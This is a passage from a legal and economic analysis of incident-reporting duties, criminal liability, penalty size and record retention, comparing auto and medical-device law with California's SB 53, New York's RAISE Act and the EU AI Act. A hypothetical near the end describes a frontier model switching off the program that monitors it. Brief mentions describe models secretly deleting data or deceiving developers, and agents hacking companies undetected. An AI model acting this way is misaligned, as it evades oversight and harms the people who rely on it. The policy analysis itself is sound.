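Takata pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud in February 2017. For about 15 years it had given carmakers false test data on its air-bag inflators to persuade them to buy. It agreed to pay $850 million to carmakers, $125 million to people injured by its air bags and a criminal fine of only $25 million, for a total of $1 billion. A grand jury also indicted three Takata executives, but they were in Japan and did not stand trial.

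In both cases, the legal victims of the fraud were customers. Deceiving a regulator is not wire fraud by itself, because the information a regulator needs is not its property. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023) that depriving someone of valuable information is not enough. Prosecutors could charge Toyota with wire fraud because it had misled car buyers, but the charge would be a poor fit for a company that hid a danger in something it did not sell.

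GM's 2015 settlement came closer to punishing a failure to report. Prosecutors charged GM with wire fraud and with a scheme to conceal the ignition defect from its regulator (Department of Justice, *General Motors Company*, 2015). According to Business Insurance (2015), Preet Bharara, the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, blamed the lack of charges against employees on gaps in the law and "siloing", the scattering of information across GM. When NHTSA weighs a company's knowledge of its obligations in setting a civil penalty, it may treat the company as knowing everything its employees knew, even if those employees never spoke to each other. That does not help to convict an individual, who must personally have had the guilty knowledge.

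Bharara also said that the law "doesn't always let us to do what we wish we could", as quoted in Claims Journal's *Problem of Corporate Siloing an Obstacle in Charging GM Employees* (2015). According to a reporter's account of his remarks on PBS, one gap was that no federal statute made it a crime simply to sell a defective car.

### Guidant and the responsible officer

Federal law on medical devices makes convictions easier. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act prohibits both failing to send the FDA a required device report and sending a false one. A first offence is a misdemeanour punishable by up to a year in prison, even if the defendant did not intend to do wrong. It becomes a felony punishable by up to three years if the defendant intended to defraud or mislead.

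Guidant made implantable defibrillators, which give the heart an electric shock when its rhythm becomes dangerous. In 2002 it learned that one model could short-circuit and fail when the patient needed it, and changed the design. Guidant told the FDA in a 2003 report that the change did not affect safety or effectiveness, and it kept selling the older units it had in stock. In March 2005 a 21-year-old student with an older unit died during a bicycle trip. His doctors told the *New York Times* after Guidant declined to warn other physicians.

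Guidant pleaded guilty to two misdemeanours in 2010. One was for the misleading 2003 report. The other was for failing to tell the FDA promptly about a correction to a second model, after it sent doctors advice meant to reduce the risk of a similar failure. The judge rejected the first plea deal because it did not put the company on probation. In January 2011 he accepted a new one, with three years' probation and about $296 million in fines and forfeiture. Prosecutors charged no executives.

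Prosecutors could in principle have charged an executive without proving intent. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, a manager can be guilty of this misdemeanour because of his or her position. The Supreme Court established the doctrine in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), a case about mislabelled drugs, and refined it in *United States v. Park* (1975), about a food warehouse infested with rats. The government must show that the officer had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so, but need not show that the officer knew about it. Officers can defend themselves by showing that they were powerless to prevent the violation.

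In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences under the doctrine for two egg-company executives, Austin and Peter DeCoster, after contaminated eggs had made thousands of people ill. Both had pleaded guilty, and the government had not claimed that they knew the eggs were contaminated.

In 2018 Olympus Medical Systems pleaded guilty after failing to file required reports with the FDA about infections linked to one of its endoscopes, and agreed to pay $85 million. Prosecutors also charged a former senior executive, Hisao Yabe, who pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour.

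Brookins objects that it is unfair to punish people as criminals without proving knowledge or intent. He proposes that NHTSA instead impose civil penalties on executives whose negligence leads to a violation. Courts usually reply that people who choose to run a business that can poison the public must take responsibility for its safety. That argument is more persuasive for a rat-infested warehouse than for an unreported incident, because a manager can inspect a warehouse but may have no practical way to know that an employee three levels down misread an ambiguous event.

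### The Gree executives

The prosecution that most directly concerned a failure to report involved dehumidifiers. The Consumer Product Safety Act requires companies to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission immediately when they obtain information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard. The agency generally treats "immediately" as within 24 hours. Knowingly and wilfully failing to report is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, and directors, officers and agents can be personally convicted.

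Charley Loh and Simon Chu were executives and part-owners of Gree USA, which distributed dehumidifiers made by its Chinese parent. By September 2012 they knew the machines could overheat and catch fire. They did not tell the Commission for at least six months, while sales continued. The recall in September 2013 covered more than two million dehumidifiers, and people reported over 450 fires.

In 2021 Gree USA pleaded guilty to failing to report, and the Gree companies agreed to pay $91 million. A Los Angeles jury convicted Loh and Chu of the same offence in November 2023 but acquitted them of wire fraud and conspiracy to commit it. They were the first individuals a jury had convicted of failing to report under the Act, which Congress had passed about fifty years earlier. In June 2025 a judge sentenced Loh to 40 months in prison and Chu to 38.

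Loh and Chu would have gone free if prosecutors had had to rely on fraud, as they did with Toyota. The offence of failing to report did not depend on what customers had lost or on whether the two men had lied to anyone. The case was also easier to prove because the company was small enough for the warnings to reach the people in charge. At GM, prosecutors would have had to trace who knew about the danger through years of committee meetings.

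| Offence | Required knowledge or intent | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| TREAD Act, section 30170 | Intent to mislead about a defect that has killed or seriously injured someone | 15 years |
| False statements, section 1001 | Knowing and wilful falsehood or concealment | Usually 5 years |
| Wire fraud | Intent to defraud someone of money or property | Usually 20 years |
| FDA law, misdemeanour | None | 1 year |
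| FDA law, felony | Intent to defraud or mislead, or an earlier conviction | 3 years |
| Consumer Product Safety Act | Knowing and wilful violation | 5 years |
| Airlines, missing report | Intentional failure | None; fine only |

### Self-incrimination

A law that punishes people for not reporting their own product's dangers may seem to force them to give evidence against themselves. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from compelling anyone to be a witness against himself in a criminal case.

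Companies cannot use the privilege against self-incrimination. The Supreme Court held in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that a corporation exists by permission of the state, which keeps the right to inspect how the corporation uses its powers. The privilege would also make corporate crime harder to prosecute, because most of the evidence is in company files. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Court extended the rule to employees who hold those files. They must hand over company documents even if the contents incriminate them, although prosecutors may not tell the jury that the employees personally produced the documents.

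EU law gives companies slightly more protection. In *Orkem* (1989), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that a company must supply facts and documents but need not give answers that admit an infringement. An AI model provider would probably claim the same protection if the European Commission asked it about an incident.

Individuals in the United States have the privilege against self-incrimination, but it does not protect all their business records. Under the required records doctrine, which goes back to *Shapiro v. United States* (1948), a person cannot use the privilege to withhold certain records that the law requires them to keep. The Supreme Court later set three conditions: the purpose of the requirement must be essentially regulatory, the records must be of a kind that the person customarily keeps, and they must have "public aspects". A pharmacist who runs a one-person business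 may therefore have to produce sales records that show an illegal sale.

Whether the right against self-incrimination protects someone who fails to report depends largely on whom the law targets. In *Marchetti v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court would not let the government punish a gambler for failing to register for a tax on betting, because betting was illegal almost everywhere and registering amounted to a confession. But in *California v. Byers* (1971), it upheld a law requiring drivers to stop after an accident and give their names, because driving is lawful, most accidents involve no crime, and the law's main purpose was to settle claims for damage. Duties to report faulty cars or AI incidents are much closer to *Byers*, because they apply to a lawful business and most reports reveal no crime.

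Employees can still refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them. If they do, the company must find someone else who can answer on its behalf, as the Supreme Court explained in *United States v. Kordel* (1970), an FDA case. This may be difficult for an AI developer if only two engineers understand what a model did and both fear prosecution.

Legislators can reduce the problem by limiting how prosecutors use a report. The Clean Water Act requires people to report oil spills but bars prosecutors from using the report against the individual who made it, except to prosecute a false statement. The government can still impose a civil penalty, and in *United States v. Ward* (1980) the Supreme Court upheld one against an oil operator who had reported his own spill.

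### Criminal liability under the AI laws

Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act makes it a crime to fail to report an incident or to report one falsely. Both laws impose civil penalties on companies, not on managers or employees. The EU AI Act likewise provides for fines on providers of systemic-risk models and creates no criminal offence.

General criminal laws would cover some false reports. New York makes it a crime to submit a written document to a public office for filing while knowing that it contains a false statement, and a felony if the person also intends to defraud the state. California punishes anyone who knowingly offers a false "instrument" for filing in a public office, though a developer could argue that an incident form is not an instrument. Neither law punishes a developer for filing nothing.

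Section 1001 does not normally apply to a report sent to a state office, because it covers matters within federal jurisdiction. It could apply if California designated a federal reporting standard under SB 53 and a developer sent its reports to a federal agency instead. Another federal law, which prosecutors used against Cruise, makes it a crime to falsify a record to influence a federal investigation. Wire fraud might cover a developer that hid an incident to keep its customers paying. It would be harder to use if only the developer's own staff had used the model involved, unless the company had also deceived investors.

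California already has a broader offence that could punish a failure to report. Section 387 of its Penal Code applies to companies and to managers with authority over a product's safety. They commit a crime if they have actual knowledge of a serious concealed danger and knowingly fail to report it to the state's workplace safety agency and warn affected employees. They have 15 days to do so, the same as under SB 53, but must act immediately if there is an imminent risk of death or great bodily harm. Under the section, a manager has actual knowledge if the information they have would convince a reasonable person in their position that the danger exists.

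This law might apply to the manager in the ammonia-leak example, who learned that the same model was running eleven other warehouses. But it covers only dangers within the authority of the agencies it lists, such as those for workplaces, vehicles or medical products. California's Office of Emergency Services is not on the list, and the law probably would not cover the theft of a model's weights.

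State homicide laws can also apply if someone dies. Steinzor points out that states have long punished reckless homicide. Because these laws concern the death rather than the failure to report, a prosecutor would have to show that the defendant's conduct caused the death. In 1980 an Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide after three young women died in a burning Pinto.

### Whether to add an offence

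The main argument for criminal liability is that fines don't punish the people who decide to stay silent. Brookins points out that shareholders pay the fine, often years after the executives responsible have collected their bonuses or left. Steinzor argues that carmakers now treat even billions of dollars in penalties and damages as routine costs, and that executives won't take defects seriously until they feel personally at risk. AI executives may feel even more pressure to stay silent, because reporting an incident could delay a release while competitors continue. A criminal offence could also cover the smaller frontier developers that SB 53 requires to report but does not fine.

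A personal duty might also help employees, because a safety manager told to drop a report can more easily refuse if signing a false one could mean prison.

The strongest argument against criminal penalties is that people should not go to prison for guessing wrong about terms as unsettled as "materially increased catastrophic risk". The threat of prison would also give them more reason to report too much or to avoid looking for problems. Lawyers would want to check every sentence, which is hard to do within New York's 72-hour deadline.

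Fear of punishment can also discourage people from reporting. US aviation regulators generally waive penalties for pilots who promptly report their own inadvertent violations to a confidential system run by NASA, because they value the reports more than the penalties. Within a week of the TREAD Act's signing, *Are Criminal Remedies the Right Way to Avoid a Repeat* (Sebok, 2000) questioned the Act's reliance on criminal law rather than civil remedies. The lack of prosecutions since supports Sebok's doubts, at least about an offence written as narrowly as section 30170.

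These objections are much weaker against an offence limited to knowing and wilful conduct, which would cover deleting an injury from a report but not an honest mistake about what "loss of control" means. The responsible officer doctrine is harder to justify for AI incidents while the definitions remain unclear. Brookins's civil penalties for negligent officers would be a milder alternative, provided the law stopped companies from paying the penalties for them.

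If California or New York wanted a criminal offence, the Consumer Product Safety Act would be a better model than the TREAD Act. The offence should not depend on whether anyone has been hurt. It should apply to people with actual authority over the report, and prosecutors should not be able to use an honest report against the person who filed it. Even then, the threat would do little to deter executives who expected the omission to go undiscovered.

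## How large a penalty for concealment must be

The fine needed to deter concealment likewise depends on the chance of discovery, and also on how much the company saves by staying silent.

### The basic condition

Suppose a company already knows about a reportable danger in its product. Reporting it costs *L*, through recalls, restrictions or lawsuits. If the company stays silent, the regulator finds out anyway with probability *p*, the detection probability, and the company then pays *L* plus a penalty *F*. Otherwise it pays nothing. Silence costs *p*(*L* + *F*) on average, so reporting is the cheaper course when that is at least *L*, which means

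*F* ≥ *L*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

With *L* at $50 million and *p* at 0.2, the penalty must be at least $50 million × 0.8/0.2, or $200 million. If the penalty is $1 million, silence costs the company an average of 0.2 × $51 million, or $10.2 million, which is almost $40 million less than reporting. A $1 million penalty would be enough only if *p* were at least 50/51, about 98 percent, and a regulator that discovered that share of incidents by itself would have little need for a reporting duty.

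The required penalty rises steeply as discovery becomes less likely. It equals *L* when *p* is 50 percent, nine times *L* at 10 percent and ninety-nine times *L* at 1 percent. Nobody has a good estimate of *p* for AI incidents, because hidden incidents are missing from any count.

Under the formula, the required penalty depends on how much the company saves by hiding a danger, not on how many people the danger might kill. A stolen model could help someone kill thousands, but if reporting the theft would cost the developer only $2 million, a penalty of $8 million is enough at the same detection probability. The penalty must be far larger for hiding an incident that would force a developer to withdraw its best-selling model, even if the danger is smaller.

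### The economics of self-reporting

The model comes from Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which assumed that offenders weigh their gain against the punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it. Becker pointed out that catching offenders costs the public money, while raising a fine costs almost nothing, so a state can save money by combining high fines with little policing. A higher chance of punishment also allows a smaller penalty. If *p* doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, the required penalty in the example falls from $200 million to $75 million.

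Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell added the possibility of confession in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). Suppose an offence carries a $1,000 fine and the authorities catch one offender in ten. They can let anyone who confesses pay just under $100, slightly less than the offender could expect to pay by keeping quiet. This makes offending barely more attractive, and the authorities no longer have to investigate the people who confess.

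People report when they expect concealment to cost them more than reporting, so a state can encourage reports by raising the penalty for concealment or by lowering the cost of reporting, *L*. At a detection probability of 0.2, every $1 million that the state takes off *L* lowers the required penalty by $4 million. California's decision to exempt incident reports from its public records law probably helps, since a confidential report brings less bad publicity. But a regulator controls only part of *L*. It can waive its own fine for a defect, but it cannot make the repairs free or stop injured people from suing.

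Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning also applies to a company that has missed the deadline and is deciding whether to confess. If it must pay the full $200 million penalty for reporting late, confessing costs it $250 million for certain, while continued silence costs $50 million on average. If the penalty for concealment were $300 million, silence would cost $70 million on average, so the state could charge up to $20 million for a late confession without making silence cheaper. The state AI laws set fines according to severity, which would allow a lower fine for late confession but does not guarantee one.

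In *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994), Jennifer Arlen identified a different problem. Monitoring employees prevents some crimes, but it also produces evidence that helps the government detect the rest. If a company is liable for those crimes regardless of its efforts, better monitoring can increase the fines it expects to pay, so it may monitor less. Likewise, an AI developer that keeps detailed logs makes it easier for investigators to prove what it knew. Arlen and Reinier Kraakman later proposed lower penalties for companies that monitor, report and cooperate. A high penalty for concealment therefore works best alongside a duty to monitor.

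### Relaxing the assumptions

A company can profit from delay even if the regulator later finds out, which the basic condition does not take into account. Suppose silence lets a developer keep selling a model for a few more months and earn $20 million that it keeps even if it is caught. The required penalty rises from $200 million to ($50 million + $20 million)/0.2 − $50 million, which is $300 million. Each dollar gained from delay adds five dollars to the required penalty, because the developer gets the dollar for certain but pays the penalty only one time in five.

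A fine that grows with each day of silence would offset this gain. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the text of the amended RAISE Act, allows a fine of $1,000 a day when a large developer operates a frontier model without filing its disclosure statement. But the maximum fine for an unreported incident is the same after one day as after one year, although a court could treat a long delay as more severe.

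The penalty can be smaller if the harm grows while the company hides it. If the company's own costs would triple to $150 million by the time of discovery, a penalty of $100 million is enough. If they would grow fivefold, reporting is cheaper even without a penalty. But growing harm reduces the penalty needed only if the company will have to pay for the extra harm, which is least likely in a catastrophe, where delay does the most damage.

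The legal penalty can be smaller if a cover-up would also damage the company's reputation. If the company would lose $150 million in business on top of *L*, the legal penalty in the example need be only $50 million. How much a company loses seems to depend on whom it has wronged. Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin found in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008) that companies caught misreporting their finances lost more than seven times as much through damaged reputation as through legal penalties. But in a 2005 study of environmental violations, Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly found that companies' losses in market value were about as large as the legal penalties, so little of the loss came from reputation. Investors expect false accounts to hurt them, whereas the victims of pollution often never buy from the polluter. Similarly, customers might leave an AI developer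 whose model had secretly deleted their data, but they have less reason to leave over a hidden risk to strangers.

Finally, a penalty cannot take more than the company has. In the example, a company with less than $250 million cannot pay both *L* and the required penalty, so a higher fine would not increase what it pays. Takata accepted a $200 million civil penalty in 2015 for reporting defects late. NHTSA's *Civil Penalty Settlements* lists two payments of $10 million and, after the company went bankrupt, four distributions from its estate, for a total of about $20.2 million, or a tenth of the penalty.

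### The current maximums

The table gives the maximum civil penalties for reporting failures. Congress set the American federal amounts by statute, and the agencies adjust them for inflation.

| Regime | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|
| NHTSA | About $27,900 per violation, up to about $139 million for a related series |
| FDA, devices | About $35,000 per violation, up to about $2.4 million in one proceeding |
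| FDA, prescription drugs | No civil fine specifically for missing side-effect reports |
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation, for large frontier developers only |
| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, for large frontier developers only |
| Illinois SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | The same as the RAISE Act |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3 percent of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

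NHTSA's maximum penalty for a related series of violations has risen about 150-fold since 2000. Before the TREAD Act, the maximum was about $925,000, and Ford paid $425,000 in 1999 for a late recall of ignition switches. The Act raised the maximum to $15 million. A 2012 law raised it to $35 million, and a 2015 law raised it to $105 million. Inflation adjustments account for the rest of the increase.

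Large companies often paid exactly the maximum fine. NHTSA collected $16.375 million from Toyota in May 2010. After an inflation adjustment raised the maximum, it collected $17.35 million from Toyota and the same amount from Ford in 2013. GM's $35 million fine over its ignition switches was also the maximum. The maximum probably kept these fines below what NHTSA would otherwise have sought.

Companies also pay less than the announced total in many settlements. Hyundai's 2020 penalty was $140 million, but NHTSA collected only $54 million of it. Hyundai had to spend part of the rest on safety and would owe the remainder only if it broke the agreement. BMW paid $10 million of a $40 million penalty in 2016. Safety spending may benefit the public, but it deters less than a cash fine if the company would have spent part of the money anyway. The *F* in the formula is what a company expects to lose,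 so neither the legal maximum nor the announced total is a reliable estimate of it.

The maximum penalties for AI developers fell before the laws took effect. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists a cut in SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million among the concessions to the bill's opponents. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. The cut made little difference for incidents that are expensive to report. If reporting an incident costs $50 million, even a $10 million penalty deters concealment only if the probability of detection is at least 83 percent.

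New York made a similar cut. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), the legislature had sought $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final amounts are $1 million and $3 million. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) says that Governor Hochul reportedly preferred a flat $1 million. The Illinois General Assembly adopted New York's final amounts in *Public Act 104-0538* (SB 315).

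California had considered a penalty that grows with the size of the model. SB 1047, the broader bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have allowed fines of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation that caused harm or threatened public safety. For a training run that cost $1 billion, the fine could have reached $100 million.

### How violations are counted

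How much a company can be fined under a "per violation" maximum depends on what the law counts as a violation. For a late defect notice, US vehicle law counts each affected vehicle separately, so a defect in 5,000 cars is enough to reach the $139 million ceiling. For missing early warning data, it counts each day, so a single missing report could cost a company about $10 million after a year. If NHTSA treated each of Honda's 1,729 omitted incidents as a separate violation, the fines would reach the ceiling on the third day at current rates.

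The ceiling applies to a "related series" of violations, so NHTSA can collect more by treating problems as unrelated. Toyota paid almost $49 million in three settlements it signed in 2010, for sticking pedals, trapped pedals and faulty steering rods, when the ceiling was about $16 million per series. The FDA has less scope to do this, because its device ceiling covers every violation in a proceeding. A manufacturer reaches that ceiling with 67 missing reports, and any more in the same proceeding add nothing to the penalty.

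SB 53 does not specify whether each day an incident goes unreported is a new violation. The more natural reading is that each unreported incident is a single violation, however long the developer waits. But the California Legislature made several related failures separately punishable. If a developer hid an incident, published a misleading statement about its safeguards and ignored the incident procedure in its own framework, the state's Attorney General could seek $1 million for each violation, or $3 million in all, and perhaps more if the developer repeated the statement.

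Under California's Assembly Bill 2, social media companies that negligently harm children can owe up to $1 million per child, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*. If SB 53 also set penalties per injured person, hiding an incident that hurt thirty people could cost $30 million instead of $1 million.

The New York and Illinois laws also don't say whether a "subsequent" violation must follow a court's finding on an earlier one. A developer that hides four incidents before anyone sues would face a maximum penalty of $10 million if each incident after the first counts as subsequent, but $4 million if the higher rate requires an earlier judgment. A court might choose the narrower reading, because heavier penalties for repeat offenders are usually based on the idea that they have already been warned.

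### A developer with $40 billion in revenue

The next table applies each maximum penalty to a developer with $40 billion in annual revenue. The NHTSA and FDA maximums show what the same conduct could cost in older industries, although neither agency regulates such a company as an AI developer. The last two columns assume that the company expects the maximum penalty.

| Maximum | Amount | Time to earn it in revenue | Detection probability needed if reporting costs $50 million | Highest reporting cost the fine can offset if *p* is 0.2 |
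|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 13 minutes | 98% | $250,000 |
| FDA devices, one proceeding | $2.4 million | 32 minutes | 95% | $600,000 |
| RAISE Act or SB 315, later violation | $3 million | 39 minutes | 94% | $750,000 |
| NHTSA, related series | $139 million | 31 hours | 26% | $35 million |
| EU AI Act | $1.2 billion | 11 days | 4% | $300 million |

Only the maximum European fine exceeds the $200 million in the worked example. The European Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026, but it must keep them proportionate. If the developer expected a fine of only 5 percent of the maximum, or $60 million, the required detection probability would rise from 4 to 45 percent.

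Revenue is also an imperfect basis for a fine. A developer that has raised billions from investors but sold almost nothing might face a maximum fine of only €15 million, even though it could afford far more. For established companies, however, a percentage cap rises with revenue, so legislators need not amend the law each time the industry grows.

Fines for retaliation against employees matter too, because a company that can silence its staff cheaply can lower *p*. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the research institute LawAI, points out that the California Labor Commissioner can fine an employer at most $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower. The developer in the table earns that much in about eight seconds. LawAI thinks a lawsuit by the employee could deter retaliation better.

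### The case for modest fines

Many reporting failures are small mistakes that deserve small fines, like the blank date fields in Honda's records, and a $200 million fine for a blank field would be absurd. These cases don't require a low maximum, because all three state laws already tie the amount to severity, so a court could treat a clerical error leniently whatever the maximum.

High fines also encourage companies to report too much. Suppose that preparing a report costs $20,000, that a concealed incident has a 20 percent chance of being detected, and that reporting a harmless event has no other consequences. With a $1 million fine, a company gains by reporting any event with more than a 10 percent chance of counting as an incident. With a $200 million fine, the threshold falls to one chance in 2,000, and the state office might have to read hundreds of trivial reports for each real one.

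This is a good objection to a very high fine that applies regardless of what the company knew, but a much weaker one to a high fine for knowing concealment. A company that sincerely thinks an event almost certainly doesn't count as an incident is not knowingly concealing one. A legislature could therefore keep $1 million as the maximum for mistakes and set a far higher maximum for knowing concealment. US vehicle law does the opposite. It caps its special penalty for knowingly false certified information at $1 million before inflation, less than a hundredth of the cap on its general penalty.

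Lawsuits give developers a strong reason to prevent incidents, but they can also make concealment more tempting. The laws in California, New York and Illinois all leave existing legal claims in place, so a developer that injures people may owe them far more than any fine. Defenders of modest fines can point to this liability, but the developer owes the compensation whether it reports the incident or the regulator discovers it, so the compensation is part of *L*. If lawsuits raise *L* from $50 million to $500 million, the penalty needed to make reporting worthwhile rises from $200 million to $2 billion.

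Extra damages for the concealment itself do help, because they add to *F*. California juries can award punitive damages for intentional concealment that injures someone, but not when a model deceives its developer without hurting anyone, since no injured person can sue. New York and Illinois also bar private lawsuits based solely on violations of their AI Acts.

Another argument for modest fines is that they may keep developers cooperative while California gathers the information it needs to regulate well. Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, and expect other laws to follow it. Some developers will report because the law requires it, whatever the fine. But when companies follow the financial incentive, a low fine distorts the evidence. If the probability of detection is 0.2, a $1 million penalty makes reporting worthwhile only when it costs $250,000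 or less. The state would then mostly receive reports of incidents that cost little to disclose, and might take the absence of costlier ones as a sign of safety.

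## Record retention, audits and the detection of missing reports

A duty to report is hard to enforce without a duty to keep records, because the chance of detecting a missing report depends partly on what the company has kept. To prove that a report is missing, a regulator has to show what happened and when the company learned of it, and most of that evidence is in the company's own files. If the company has deleted those files, the regulator may know about an injury but be unable to prove that the company should have reported it.

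### When it pays to destroy records

Suppose a company has hidden an event and faces a fine *F* if investigators prove it. Investigators look into the event with probability *s*. If the company has kept its records, they prove the violation. If it has destroyed them, they prove it only with probability *r*, from other evidence, but they can impose a separate penalty *D* for the missing records. Keeping the records costs the company *sF* on average, while destroying them costs *s*(*rF* + *D*). Destruction is cheaper unless

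*D* ≥ (1 − *r*)*F*.

If *r* is 0.2 and the fine for concealment is $200 million, the penalty for destroying records must be at least $160 million. Raising only the fine for concealment therefore makes destroying records more tempting.

If no law requires the company to keep the records, *D* is often zero. The federal law used against Cruise makes it a crime to destroy records in order to obstruct a federal matter, but prosecutors must prove that intent. It also may not cover incident reports under the state AI laws, which go to state offices. In federal lawsuits, a judge can tell the jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them. Neither rule will usually apply to a company that deletes all its logs after 30 days, whether or not they look suspicious. Under a retention rule, a missing file can be a violation whatever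 the company's reason for deleting it.

### What carmakers and medical companies must keep

Part 576 of NHTSA's regulations requires makers of vehicles, tyres and child seats to keep all records about malfunctions that may affect safety, including warranty paperwork and internal emails. They must do this even if they doubt that there is a defect. In 2015 Congress told NHTSA to extend the retention period from five years to at least ten. The longer period took effect on 15 October 2024, according to the Federal Register (2024), but NHTSA kept the period for records underlying early warning reports at five years.

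The Center for Auto Safety had asked for a record retention period of at least 20 years. It pointed out that 44 percent of NHTSA's 43 open defect petitions and investigations involved products that had entered production more than ten years earlier. Design records may be even older. NHTSA replied that manufacturers usually keep records longer than required, and that it can prove a defect from a vehicle's performance alone.

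GM's ignition switch case gives both sides some support. An engineer approved the switch in 2002 and the recall came in 2014, so even a ten-year rule would have let GM discard the approval in 2012. GM still had the evidence, as NHTSA would have predicted. But a company has least reason to keep old records voluntarily when they incriminate it. A case about a late report depends on what the maker knew and when, which cannot be proved from the car's performance, even if that performance proves the car is defective.

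The FDA's device rules are more useful for finding omissions because they cover decisions not to report. eCFR's *What are the requirements for establishing and maintaining MDR files* (section 803.18) requires the file on an adverse event to include all documentation of how the manufacturer decided whether the event was reportable. Section 803.17 requires written procedures for documenting the information the manufacturer evaluated and for giving the FDA access to it. Similarly, a manufacturer that corrects or removes a device without telling the FDA must record its justification, and a designated person must review it, according to eCFR.

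### What AI developers must keep

SB 53's only retention rule concerns redactions. Under the California Legislature's text, a frontier developer that removes trade secrets or security details from a document it must publish has to keep the unredacted information for five years. The Act sets no retention period for incident reports, test results, or the evidence behind the quarterly summaries of internal-use risk.

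The version of the RAISE Act that the New York State Legislature passed in June 2025 would have required a large developer to keep its unredacted safety protocol, with the dates of any revisions, for as long as it deployed the model plus five years. The same period would have applied to testing records, according to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms that the amended Act replaced this requirement with California's rule. Under that rule, a developer that published its framework without redactions would not have to keep anything, and one whose model stayed in use for six years could discard the unredacted text while customers still relied on the model.

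Under the EU Code of Practice, signatories keep the information they gather on serious incidents for at least five years from the date of the documentation or the incident, whichever is later. They keep detailed descriptions of a model's architecture, evaluations, safety measures and integration into other systems for at least ten years after placing the model on the market. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* from artificialintelligenceact.eu describes the ten-year rule as covering detailed records of safety and risk management in general. The rule in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is narrower, because the provision on keeping track of key decisions is in a separate paragraph that sets no period.

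| Rule | Records | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA, part 576 | Malfunctions that may affect safety | 10 years |
| NHTSA, part 576 | Records behind early warning reports | 5 years |
| FDA, device manufacturers and importers | Event files, including decisions not to report | 2 years from the event or the device's expected life, whichever is longer |
| FDA, user facilities | Event files | 2 years from the event |
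| FDA, unreported device corrections and removals | Justification for not reporting | 2 years beyond the device's expected life |
| FDA, drugs on the market | All adverse experiences known to the company | 10 years |
| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | Unredacted information from published documents | 5 years |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | Safety protocol and testing records | Deployment plus 5 years |
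| EU Code, incidents | Information gathered on serious incidents | 5 years |
| EU Code, models | Descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safety measures | 10 years after market placement |

None of these AI rules clearly requires a company to keep logs of its agents' actions, or a record of an event it examined and decided not to report. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, relays the Commission's view that providers should document relevant information continuously, before a serious incident occurs, but a provider still has to decide what is relevant. The AI Act will require logs from high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to be kept for at least six months. Those rules do not yet apply, and they cover listed uses of AI rather than frontier models as such.

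### How deleted logs block a later check

Suppose that in May 2027 a frontier model writing code inside the company that built it switches off a program that monitors it. This does not happen in a test designed to provoke such behavior. An engineer and a lawyer discuss the episode in a chat, conclude that it does not demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, and file no report. The company deletes agent logs after 30 days and chats after 90. In January 2028 a former contractor tells California's Attorney General about the episode.

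The company answers that the model shut down the program by accident while freeing memory, which may be true. The logs would have recorded the commands the model ran and perhaps the reasoning it wrote out, so an expert might have been able to tell an accident from deception. The chat would have shown what the engineer and the lawyer knew. Without these records, the Attorney General probably cannot prove that a reportable incident occurred. The company did not violate SB 53 by deleting them unless it had promised in its framework to keep them.

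A medical device maker that decided not to report an adverse event would have to keep a record of that decision for at least two years, and an FDA inspector could cite the maker if the record was missing. A signatory to the EU Code might have to keep the logs in the example, but it could argue that an event it judged harmless was not relevant to any serious incident.

Thirty days is also short compared with the time some AI incidents take to surface. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Newsom issued on 18 September, refers to AI agents that had worked to hack other companies, "in some instances undetected for months".

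### How omissions come to light

Most omissions are discovered because someone outside the company has part of the evidence. Often these are injured people and their lawyers, who can demand internal documents through a lawsuit. At GM, an expert working for a dead driver's family found that the switch had been changed.

But lawyers work for their clients and do not always tell the regulator what they find. The *New York Times* reported in 2001 that lawyers and consultants had noticed the pattern of Firestone tyre failures by 1996 and had not told NHTSA, partly because they feared that an inconclusive investigation would weaken their cases. Settlements can also require the parties to keep documents confidential.

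Hospitals provide a more systematic check on device makers because they must report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer. The FDA can compare the two sets of reports to estimate how many are missing. Suppose a manufacturer reports 80 deaths, hospitals report 50, and 40 appear in both sets. The manufacturer has reported 40 of the 50 deaths that hospitals reported, or 80 percent. If it reported all deaths at that rate, there were about 100 deaths and it left out 20, including 10 that no hospital reported. This estimate is too low if hospitals and manufacturers tend to notice the same deaths, which is likely when hospitals send their reports to both. Patients and doctors can also report to the FDA directly.

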